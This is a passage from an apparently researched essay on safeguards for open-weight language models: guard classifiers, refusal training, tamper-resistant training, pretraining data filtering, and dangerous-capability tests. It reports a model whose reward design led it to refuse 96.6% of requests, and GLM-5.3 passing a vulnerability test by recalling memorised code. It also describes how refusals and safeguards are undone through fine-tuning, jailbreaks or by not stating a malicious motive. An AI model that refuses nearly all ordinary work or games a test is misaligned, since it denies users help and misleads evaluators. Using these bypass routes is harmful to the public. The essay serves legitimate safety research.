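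Shieldstral does very well for its size but is well behind NVIDIA's guard on RTP-LX. OpenAI's guard leads in two rows, and Mistral ran it at the high reasoning setting, which makes it write much more before giving a verdict. Size evidently matters less than training, since Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and comes last in every row.

These scores depend heavily on the settings each evaluator chose. On ToxicChat prompts, the Qwen team reports 82.8 for its 8-billion-parameter guard in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. Mistral averaged the two modes and got 75.6. Another Alibaba team ran the guard in strict mode and got 63.6 (*PGuard*, 2026).

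The Qwen team's headline average has a similar problem. The guard scores 90.0 on English prompts against 87.0 for the best rival, but that average uses the better of its two modes on each test. A deployer has to pick a mode without knowing the correct labels. With either mode used throughout, the team's own figures average about 86, slightly below that rival. The guard still leads on English answers in either mode.

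False alarms matter at least as much to a business. *PGuard* reports that the same Qwen guard, in strict mode, blocked 13.0% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that the paper treated as benign traffic. The paper promotes a competing design, and some of those prompts may not have been benign. Even so, a company that refused one request in eight would soon loosen the settings or switch the guard off.

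### DeepSeek's filter

*DeepSeek-R1*, which *Nature* published in September 2025, describes a filter for which DeepSeek wrote a keyword list and a review prompt for V3, a model it already had. The filter required no new guard model or guard training.

However, using V3 as a reviewer takes a lot of compute, because it shares R1's underlying architecture and so is as large as the model it checks. DeepSeek says it chose V3 to balance effectiveness and efficiency. The keyword list keeps the compute manageable, because V3 reviews only the conversations that contain a match. But a harmful request that uses none of the listed words never reaches V3.

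DeepSeek classified each answer to its safety questions as unsafe, a refusal or safe. It published the rates of unsafe answers and refusals, and the last column of the table shows the remainder, which is the rate of safe answers.

| R1 on DeepSeek's own questions | Unsafe | Refused | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary questions, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
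| Jailbreaks, no filter | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| Jailbreaks, with filter | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

The filter turned unsafe answers into refusals but did not improve R1's answers. On ordinary questions, it also reduced the share of safe answers by about five points. Both results are expected from a system that can withdraw an exchange but not rewrite it. Under jailbreaks, the tradeoff looks excellent because most of what the filter removed was harmful.

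The benefit varied by subject. The share of unsafe responses fell from 28.9% to 6.6% for questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, but only from 32.5% to 13.0% for the category that includes self-harm, threats and privacy violations. On HarmBench, a public test, R1's safety score rose from 35.0 to 89.3. DeepSeek attributes much of the low starting score to R1 writing out copyrighted song lyrics on request. A large gain on a safety benchmark can therefore have little to do with dangerous knowledge.

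### What a guard adds to the bill

Suppose a company runs a 3-billion-parameter guard beside a main model with 49 billion active parameters. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, which in some large models are only a fraction of the total. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so the main model uses about 98 billion operations per token and the guard about 6 billion. If the guard reads every token once, it adds about 6% to the compute.

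Many deployers would want to check the prompt before the main model starts work, and then check the answer in the light of the prompt. The guard then reads the prompt twice. With *P* tokens in the prompt and *R* in the answer, the added share is

(3/49) × (2*P* + *R*) / (*P* + *R*).

This comes to 9.2% when the prompt and answer are the same length, and 11.4% for a 3,000-token document with a 500-token answer. It can never exceed 12.2%. Software can sometimes save the guard's work on the prompt and reuse it when checking the answer, but only if the text before the prompt is identical in both checks. In Llama Guard's format that text differs, because it includes the instruction to judge either the user or the assistant.

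Checking each policy separately multiplies the cost. Shieldstral's model card recommends asking one question per policy, and because the question comes before the text, the guard must reread the text each time. Asking five questions about a complete conversation would cost about 31%. Mistral also offers a cheaper option, which is to list all the categories in the instruction and ask a single broad question, but the answer doesn't show which policy the text broke.

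Live checking with an ordinary guard takes even more compute. The Qwen team simulated a service that resubmits the whole answer so far after every 32 tokens. For a 512-token answer, the guard runs 16 times and reads 4,352 tokens, 8.5 times the length of the answer. Even leaving out the prompt, our 3-billion-parameter guard would add about 52% to the compute the main model spends on its answer. A streaming guard reads each token once, which brings this back to 6%, so Alibaba had a good commercial reason to build one.

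These figures count only arithmetic, but real servers also spend time moving data and waiting. *PGuard* measured serving costs on shared hardware and found that adding a large guard model could raise them to as much as 2.7 times the cost of running the main model alone. A small guard should add much less. Mistral says Shieldstral fits on a single chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a deployer could also run it on a separate, cheap machine.

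PGuard instead reads the main model's internal states as that model runs, so nothing has to process the text a second time. On three Qwen models it reduced output by less than 3%. The main model's weights stay frozen, so a deployer can still remove the guard. But Alibaba has to select layers and train the guard again for every main model, whereas Llama Guard or Shieldstral can check text from any model. The guard that needs the least computation is therefore less separable than the others. If developers cared most about separability, they would have little reason to work on designs like this one.

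### Refusal training doesn't fit the simple story

Meta, Google and Alibaba all release chat models that have been through refusal training, which is harder to explain by separability. Refusal training changes the main model's weights and takes training effort, and a developer who gets it wrong has to train again. If separability alone explained adoption, refusal training should be about as rare as tamper-resistant training.

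Training a model with a guard can also make the model worse. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to train Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. At first the reward was 1 if the guard judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. An independent guard then rated 100% of the model's answers safe, up from 64.7%, but the model achieved this by refusing 96.6% of requests.

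The team then changed the reward to combine a second model's helpfulness score with a heavy penalty for unsafe answers and a smaller one for refusals. When the model trained with this reward answered directly, 98.1% of its answers were safe and its refusal rate was 5.3%, lower than before training. When it reasoned first, its scores on some other tests fell modestly, such as from 55.9 to 51.2 on a test of scientific knowledge.

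A company that has built a guard model can also use it for refusal training, which changes another model's weights. One experiment did this with only about 20,000 training examples. This makes the division between cheap safeguards outside the model and costly ones inside it less clear.

Developers already train their chat models after pretraining to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and they can train refusals at the same stage. If the refusals turn out badly, a developer can redo this stage without repeating pretraining. But some tamper-resistance methods are also applied late in training, so this convenience can't fully explain why developers adopted refusals and not tamper resistance. Another likely reason is that refusals benefit a company that hosts its own model. The company wants the model to refuse a customer who asks for help with a crime, because the answer would appear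 under the company's name. Tamper resistance does nothing for that hosted service, because customers can't modify the weights.

DeepSeek is the best case for the original explanation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by outside researchers, describes R1 as lacking extensive safety training and finds some evidence that it is substantially less safe than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests without the filter, jailbreaks also drew unsafe answers from R1 more than twice as often as from V3, whose rate was 36.4%. DeepSeek seems to have relied on a detachable filter for R1 instead of doing more to make the weights themselves safe. But this was only one model, and the other developers mostly combined filters with safety training.

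### Leaving the guard out

Leaving out a guard model takes no skill, whereas undoing refusal training requires some fine-tuning or a good jailbreak. Because the guard can be left out, outside tests are also less informative. Testers who use a company's hosted service may be measuring the model and its filter together, in which case they learn little about how the model behaves without the filter.

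A good argument for publishing guard models is that most deployers are honest and have a strong reason to keep them switched on. A bank or a school that builds a chatbot on an open model doesn't want it to insult people or give a distressed teenager dangerous advice. Guards also catch harmful outputs when the user means no harm. Mistral, which released Shieldstral as a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, makes essentially this argument when it presents the guard as something every product needs.

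But publishing a guard doesn't mean people use it. Mistral offers Shieldstral only for customers to run themselves. Its model card showed 166 downloads in the previous month, when the guard was still new. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million a month for gpt-oss-120b. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one large deployer can serve millions of people from a single copy, but these figures provide no evidence that most people who run open models also run a guard.

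Guards can also fail on subjects where misuse would do the most harm. *PGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard's generative version scored 0.085 out of 1 on the biology questions in WMDP, a set of technical questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. It scored 0.951 on biology prompts from a benchmark of hazardous scientific requests. The scores probably differ because WMDP's questions read like an exam and don't state a harmful purpose. A guard strict enough to catch them would also block many biology students. If the guard lets them through, the developer still doesn't learn how well the main model can answer them.

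## Experiments on making safeguards survive modification

Anyone who downloads a model can leave out the guard and fine-tune away the refusals. Tamper-resistant training tries to make safeguards more durable, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make harmful retraining slow and expensive while keeping the model useful to everyone else.

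In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who can change the weights freely but has limited computing power. They exclude attackers who could use a large share of the original pretraining compute, since they could train their own model without safeguards. They also point out that overwriting the weights with random noise would resist tampering perfectly. Any test of a safeguard therefore has to measure both what the model can still do and what an attacker can get out of it.

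### Two earlier methods

*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed "task blocking", or training a model so that adapting it to one harmful task takes more compute, data and skill, while its intended use stays intact. The method used meta-learning, which trains a model while accounting for how it will respond to later training. Simpler penalties during training had barely made harmful adaptation harder. The experiments used small language models of an older type, not chatbots.

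*Representation Noising* (2024) applied a different idea to a chat model, Llama 2 7B. As a model reads text, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent what it has read. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three parts of the method's training objective. One weakens the model's ability to predict harmful text, another preserves its performance on harmless tasks, and the third pushes its activations on harmful text towards random noise at every layer. This should leave little useful information in the model for an attacker to build on. *Representation Noising* reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples.

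### TAR: training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues combined these ideas in a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which they tested mainly on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge, the researchers pushed the model's activations on hazardous text towards fixed random vectors and kept training it on harmless text. This alone cut the model's accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, the proxy test for hazardous knowledge, to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But fine-tuning attacks brought accuracy back to 61.6% on average, so the researchers added a second phase.

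In the inner loop of that phase, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, much as an attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how well the copy now handles such text and adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less. It then discards the copy and simulates another attack. The researchers repeated this 750 times, for a total of about 48,000 steps of simulated attack.

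The training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ<sub>TR</sub> · E[*L*<sub>TR</sub>(attack(θ))] + λ<sub>retain</sub> · *L*<sub>retain</sub>(θ).

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack, and E is an average over the kinds of attack in the training set. The penalty *L*<sub>TR</sub> is high when the attacked copy predicts hazardous text confidently, and the penalty *L*<sub>retain</sub> is high when the original model gets worse at ordinary text. The two λs are fixed weightings, set at 4 and 1 for biology. Unlike in an ordinary safeguard, the first penalty applies to attack(θ) instead of θ, so a model that behaves well only until somebody modifies it is still penalized.

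The researchers found that the choice of *L*<sub>TR</sub> mattered a great deal. Earlier work had tried to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. When they tried this, the errors shot up for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell back, so the attacker recovered quickly. They used entropy instead, which measures how evenly a model spreads its predictions:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

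where the sum runs over every possible next token and *p* is the probability the model gives it. Suppose there were only four possible tokens. A copy that gave one of them 97% and the others 1% each would have an entropy of 0.17, while a copy that gave each 25% would have the maximum, 1.39. TAR sets *L*<sub>TR</sub> to −*H*, which favours weights that leave the attacked copy guessing. With this penalty, the simulated attacker eventually failed at all 64 steps.

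The other penalty, *L*<sub>retain</sub>, averages the following quantity over harmless texts *x*:

prediction error on *x* + ‖*h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)‖².

The second term is the squared distance between the model's current activations and those it had before this phase began. It penalizes changes to how the model represents ordinary text.

Calculating exactly how a small change in θ would carry through 64 steps of fine-tuning would take too much memory and time, so the researchers treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. They work out which change would reduce the penalty for the attacked copy and apply it to the original.

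They then tested the finished model against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the results. The last column shows accuracy on a general knowledge test, excluding subjects close to the restricted one.

| WMDP subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack | Best other method, after attack | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
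| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% / 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% / 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% / 60.7% |

On these figures TAR performed far better than every other method, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 points on average. The "after attack" columns are also averages, whereas a real attacker needs only the one attack that works best, and some of the 26 attacks did succeed.

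A version of TAR meant to protect refusals did much worse. After attacks, it complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Its score for conversational ability also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, and the small improvement in refusals gave companies little reason to accept that loss.

### What independent tests found

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025; first released in December 2024) re-tested representation noising and TAR and found weaknesses. The team came from Princeton and Google, so some staff at Google, which publishes open models, knew about these weaknesses early on.

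Qi and colleagues began by repeating the inventors' own tests several times, and the results varied widely. In three 1,000-step tests on TAR, the worst of five runs brought accuracy on the biology questions back above 60%, close to its level before the safeguard was applied. With representation noising, the worst runs in several settings left the model about as harmful as an unprotected one. The inventors' published figures fell within the range Qi and colleagues observed, so the original reports weren't false, but they presented a favorable result as if it were typical.

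TAR also did more damage than the general knowledge scores had suggested. The next table compares Llama 3 8B with the corrected biology version of TAR. Qi and colleagues tried two prompt formats and reported the one that gave the model higher scores.

| Test | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
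| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The multiple-choice test probably missed most of the damage to the model because it only required picking a letter. When the model had to write out its working, it often produced gibberish. It also became more willing to answer other kinds of harmful requests, perhaps because the extra training had undone some of its refusal training.

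Tamirisa and colleagues have since revised their paper. They found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained hazardous material, and that a software bug had let their tests repeat the order of examples used in training. According to Qi and colleagues, they had originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, with consistent protection up to 500 and variable results after that. The 1,000-step re-tests don't refute this narrower claim.

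In their 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues also put the state of the art at several hundred steps, counting only tests by people other than the inventors. Dan Hendrycks, who helped create TAR, and Peter Henderson, who helped re-test it, are both co-authors, so this assessment doesn't come only from the method's critics. The team estimates that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A safeguard that lasts for 500 steps might deter a casual user, but it would hardly slow down someone planning a biological attack.

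Qi and colleagues compare evaluating tamper resistance to certifying a safe. One standard rating means a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. Developers of tamper-resistant models have no equivalent standard. *TamperTest* tries to provide part of one by measuring a model's safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning, instead of only at the start and end. It combines the results into a single score, which makes models easier to compare. Its first tests, on several open-weight models, exposed failures in existing defences.

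### Deep Ignorance: removing the knowledge before training

Post-training methods try to suppress what a model has already learned, whereas O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent the model from learning it. The team, from EleutherAI (an open research group), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific and instructional material.

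Their filtering pipeline has two stages. The first searched every training document for technical terms that a Llama model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two matches, which made up more than 91% of the pretraining text, passed without further checks. The rest could go to the second stage, a small classifier that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish text related to biological threats from ordinary biology.

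From the main pretraining text, the researchers removed every document that the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier, which is meant to reduce false alarms, only on the final 50 billion tokens and only for one version of the model. There it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the compute needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. The percentage should be lower for larger models, because the filter processes each document once regardless of model size, while the compute needed to train on that document rises with the number of parameters. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, the share would be about 0.08%.

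The team had to fix WMDP before using it to measure the result, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They removed items that other models could answer without seeing the question, and made a version in which the model never saw the four options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Those models showed no measurable loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

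The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best post-training methods withstood. For comparison, the researchers used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text and had done best in earlier tests. They left out TAR because they considered it too computationally demanding and delicate.

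In absolute terms, such an attack still takes little data, computing time or money. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the model's training text. The attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that this would cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is not much, but argue that finding suitable text may be harder, since the creators of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. Nobody has measured how good an attacker's data would have to be.

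### Ignorant models can still read

Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model the information it lacked. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well.

Models trained with circuit breaking answered poorly even when the prompt included the abstract, so combining circuit breaking with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no combination withstood attacks in which the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

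How much this matters depends on how the attacker would get the information. Somebody who can find the right paper could also read it without a model, as O'Brien and colleagues note. A model that wasn't trained on the subject might still explain the paper or connect it with others, though perhaps less well than one that was. Human experts search for answers in their own field better than beginners do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

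The team also tried to improve on filtering by training the model on false information about biological threats. This didn't help, and it often raised the model's scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the biological-sounding text taught the model to exploit clues in the test.

### Where filtering works, and where it may not

The best-known contrary result comes from OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which reported that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. This is hard to reconcile with the *Deep Ignorance* result because developers often don't document how much they filtered or how. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also far smaller and weaker than gpt-oss, and the team stopped training them soon after they could answer half of the WMDP biology questions.

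The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more positive about gpt-oss. It cites the model as a case of a major developer adopting such techniques, and notes that OpenAI's maliciously fine-tuned versions stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. That doesn't show the filtering worked, since the model may not have been capable enough to reach the threshold even without filtering. The report also lists the real-world effectiveness of these methods as a gap in the evidence.

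Filtering training data seems to work best for detailed knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable part of the text. It has worked poorly for toxic language, and models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen the toxic material. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that removing documents doesn't remove these tendencies because a model needs no precise facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. Casper and colleagues add that filtering narrow scientific topics has also failed, while filtering whole fields has worked better.

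Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. To fix a security hole, a programmer has to understand how somebody could exploit it, and bug reports, patches and textbooks all explain this. Removing such text from the training data might produce a model that writes insecure code. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and it is also a commercial problem for companies that sell coding models.

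Newer work addresses some of these weaknesses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual words and passages rather than whole documents, because unwanted text often appears in documents that are otherwise good training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of biological models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse only at tasks involving viral proteins, and the drop tended to be bigger in larger models. This is mildly reassuring about whether filtering works on larger models, although protein models differ greatly from chatbots.

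*DETER* (2026) reports less reassuring results. It used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tested models with up to about 1 billion parameters. It compared filtering with a stronger method that also trains the model against the medical material throughout pretraining. It measured resistance by how much medical text it took to bring a model's prediction error down to that of an unfiltered model. At the largest size, this took 100,000 tokens with filtering alone and 2.09 million with the stronger method. That is about twenty times as much text, but still only 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining.

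The filtered model in *DETER* caught up with the unfiltered version after 100,000 tokens of further training, while the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted 305 million tokens. Much of this gap probably arises because the two teams measured different things. A model can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical writing, which lowers its prediction error, without learning the facts needed to answer an expert's question. The *DETER* models had also seen only about 21 billion tokens in pretraining, so the unfiltered version was easier to catch. Until researchers test both methods on the same models with the same measure, nobody can say how much resistance filtering would give a large model.

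### Effects on ordinary fine-tuning

People customise open models for good reasons. Tse and colleagues mention adapting them to neglected languages and specialised professional work. If tamper resistance made this harder, a developer committed to openness would have a principled reason to reject it.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their biology-restricted model on economics texts. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, but only from 28.1% to 30.1% on the hazardous questions. This is encouraging, but economics is far removed from biological weapons. They also warn that users whose data contains some of the restricted material may get a model that performs poorly at everything. A hospital or a vaccine laboratory would have trouble avoiding this problem.

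Even before any fine-tuning, the biology version of TAR often responded with nonsense to harmless questions near the restricted subject. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 such questions, including "What is microbiology?", and measured the perplexity of its answers. Perplexity is how hard a text is for another language model to predict, and it tends to be high for garbled writing. The average rose from 3.8 to 16.4.

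Filtering interferes much less. A filtered model accepts fine-tuning like any other, and the *Deep Ignorance* models did as well as the unfiltered one outside biology. But filtering removes knowledge for every user, including those who want it for legitimate work, such as vaccine researchers. They would need more data and more fine-tuning, though they could also put the relevant papers in the prompt. Attackers can use the same workaround, which weakens the safeguard but also limits the harm to honest users.

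Durable safeguards can even benefit businesses, since a company that adapts a model to its own documents would usually want the safeguards to last. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles. The protection from circuit breaking soon disappeared, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of the hazardous material.

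The openness explanation therefore looks plausible for TAR, which made the model worse for nearly everyone, but weak for filtering, which affects few users and leaves them a workaround. However, these experiments tested customisation on only a couple of convenient datasets, and none followed a business or laboratory trying to build something.

### Why developers might pass over a cheap filter

The re-tests support the view that TAR and similar methods were too immature to ship. Their absence from released models is therefore very weak evidence about developers' motives.

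Data filtering is a more informative case because it takes little compute and has at least some good evidence behind it. If compute costs determined which safeguards developers adopted, they should have adopted filtering about as readily as guard models. But adoption was limited, judging by Casper and colleagues' audit. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes most frontier labs as using basic filtering, though O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer that mentioned filtering gave precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result.

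The difficulty of correcting a mistake probably deterred developers from filtering more than its lack of separability did, since they adopted refusal training even though it isn't separable either. Correcting a filtering mistake may mean repeating the whole pretraining run. Lack of separability is still a better explanation than the compute required, because a developer can't put missing documents back into a model that has finished training.

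Competition would produce much the same behaviour. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text and finds that large models can learn useful things even from very noisy data. It concerns low quality rather than danger, but it describes a general conflict between deleting text and the trend towards training on more of it. A company chasing a stronger rival could see discarding 8% of its documents, many of them scientific, as a handicap. *Deep Ignorance* found no such handicap, but it tested only models too weak to compete with any on the market.

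Timing weakens both arguments. O'Brien and colleagues published their results in August 2025, and Casper and colleagues chose their ten models that October. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was already months old, so its developers couldn't have known how well filtering would resist tampering, although filtering for safety was not a new idea. Models whose training began in 2026 would be a fairer test.

Whether companies adopt token-level filtering could help distinguish between the remaining explanations. It discards less of the useful text than deleting whole documents does, but a developer still can't reverse it after training. If companies adopt it, the loss of useful data had probably deterred them. If they don't, even though it proves cheap and accurate in large models, fear of an expensive mistake becomes the more likely reason.

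## Testing open-weight models for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation doesn't change the model, so it can't ruin its mathematical ability, as TAR did, or remove knowledge a vaccine researcher could use, as filtering does. A developer who regrets running one has lost only time and money. If separability decided what developers adopted, they would have taken up these evaluations about as readily as guard models.

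### What a test needs

A test begins with a threat model, which specifies the attacker and the harm. Testing whether a model can help a beginner make a known pathogen requires different tasks from testing whether it can help a criminal gang attack more networks at once. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI used the company's threshold for "High" capability in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

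Testers have to use substitute tasks, because they can't build a weapon to see whether the model helps. Most biology tests ask harmless questions about skills that a weapons project would need, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Cyber tests can be more realistic, because attacking a simulated network hurts nobody. One common type is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text.

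Tasks should also be new to the model. Irregular, a security research firm, tested whether Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities that testers had planted in open-source code. Memorized code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code was in the model's training data.

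Testers need human baselines, because a score of 60% on a troubleshooting test means little until experts have taken the same test. They also need strong elicitation, which means giving the model good tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training so that it performs as well as it can. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. For an open-weight model, strong elicitation includes a tampering evaluation.

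Most of these parts came from outside the companies that specialise in open weights. OpenAI developed the tampering method used on gpt-oss, with feedback from two non-profits, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Academics created public tests such as WMDP, Cybench and ExploitBench. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built simulated networks and testing software called Inspect. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assembled 285 hacking challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. An open-weight developer could therefore run a respectable cyber test with existing tools, but it would have to find its own biologists to test for biological risks.

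### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could continue training it. The team tested the model's capabilities in biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement, the third risk in OpenAI's framework, because they judged the model far from that threshold.

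They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without hurting its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using specialist data and giving it a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The results show that testing only the released version can understate a model's capabilities. On one set of long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer. The modified version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, but it did much worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

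Establishing expert baselines took considerable effort. For one new test, OpenAI asked specialists to write up procedures they had used themselves that weren't available online. The specialists submitted more than 100, and OpenAI kept 52. Twelve people with relevant doctorates then answered a question about each procedure.

The team compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's biology tests, modified gpt-oss beat o3 on only one, by one point, and lost on the rest. It generally beat the other open models, though often by very little. On four further tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than R1 with a browser.

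Cyber training barely improved the model's performance. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so training could not help by removing refusals, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model had not reached High capability in either domain, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

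OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision to release gpt-oss itself. The team tampered with gpt-oss but not with the Chinese models it was compared with. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them, so it doesn't undermine the decision to release. A bigger problem is that the team did not further pretrain the model on the biology documents that had been filtered out, and used fairly simple software around the model, so the "worst case" is only the worst that one well-equipped team achieved with the methods it tried.

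*Deep Ignorance* also helps explain why data filtering had so little effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half, whereas *Deep Ignorance* removed every flagged document from its main pretraining text. OpenAI then judged the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a different model whose training data it had not cut this way. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence against more thorough filtering.

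Z.ai's models suggest that the cyber result may not generalise either. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes all of its improvement over GLM-5.2, which shares its base model, to post-training, and reports that cyber ability developed faster than the company expected. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 solved none of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, whereas GLM-5.3 completed three of 13. Z.ai may have spent far more than OpenAI's hypothetical attacker would, but further training can draw much more cyber ability out of the same base model.

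### Who else is testing

China has researchers who can test models for dangerous capabilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which tests models for cyber offence, manipulation and strategic deception, and tries out ways to reduce the risks. The laboratory has also covered biological and chemical dangers, self-replication and collusion between models. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings before "red lines" that a model should never cross. So a national lack of expertise can't explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba publish so little, though a start-up may still lack the staff.

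Government institutes have concentrated on cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that required more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

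AISI also ran the models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that the best open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and none of them has defenders.

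GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found more mixed results. The model refused most of the 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers used public jailbreaks. It never refused the ten tasks that asked it to develop a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose. SaferAI's tasks may have been closer to the second kind, which would explain the different results. An attacker can avoid many of the refusals by not mentioning a bad motive.

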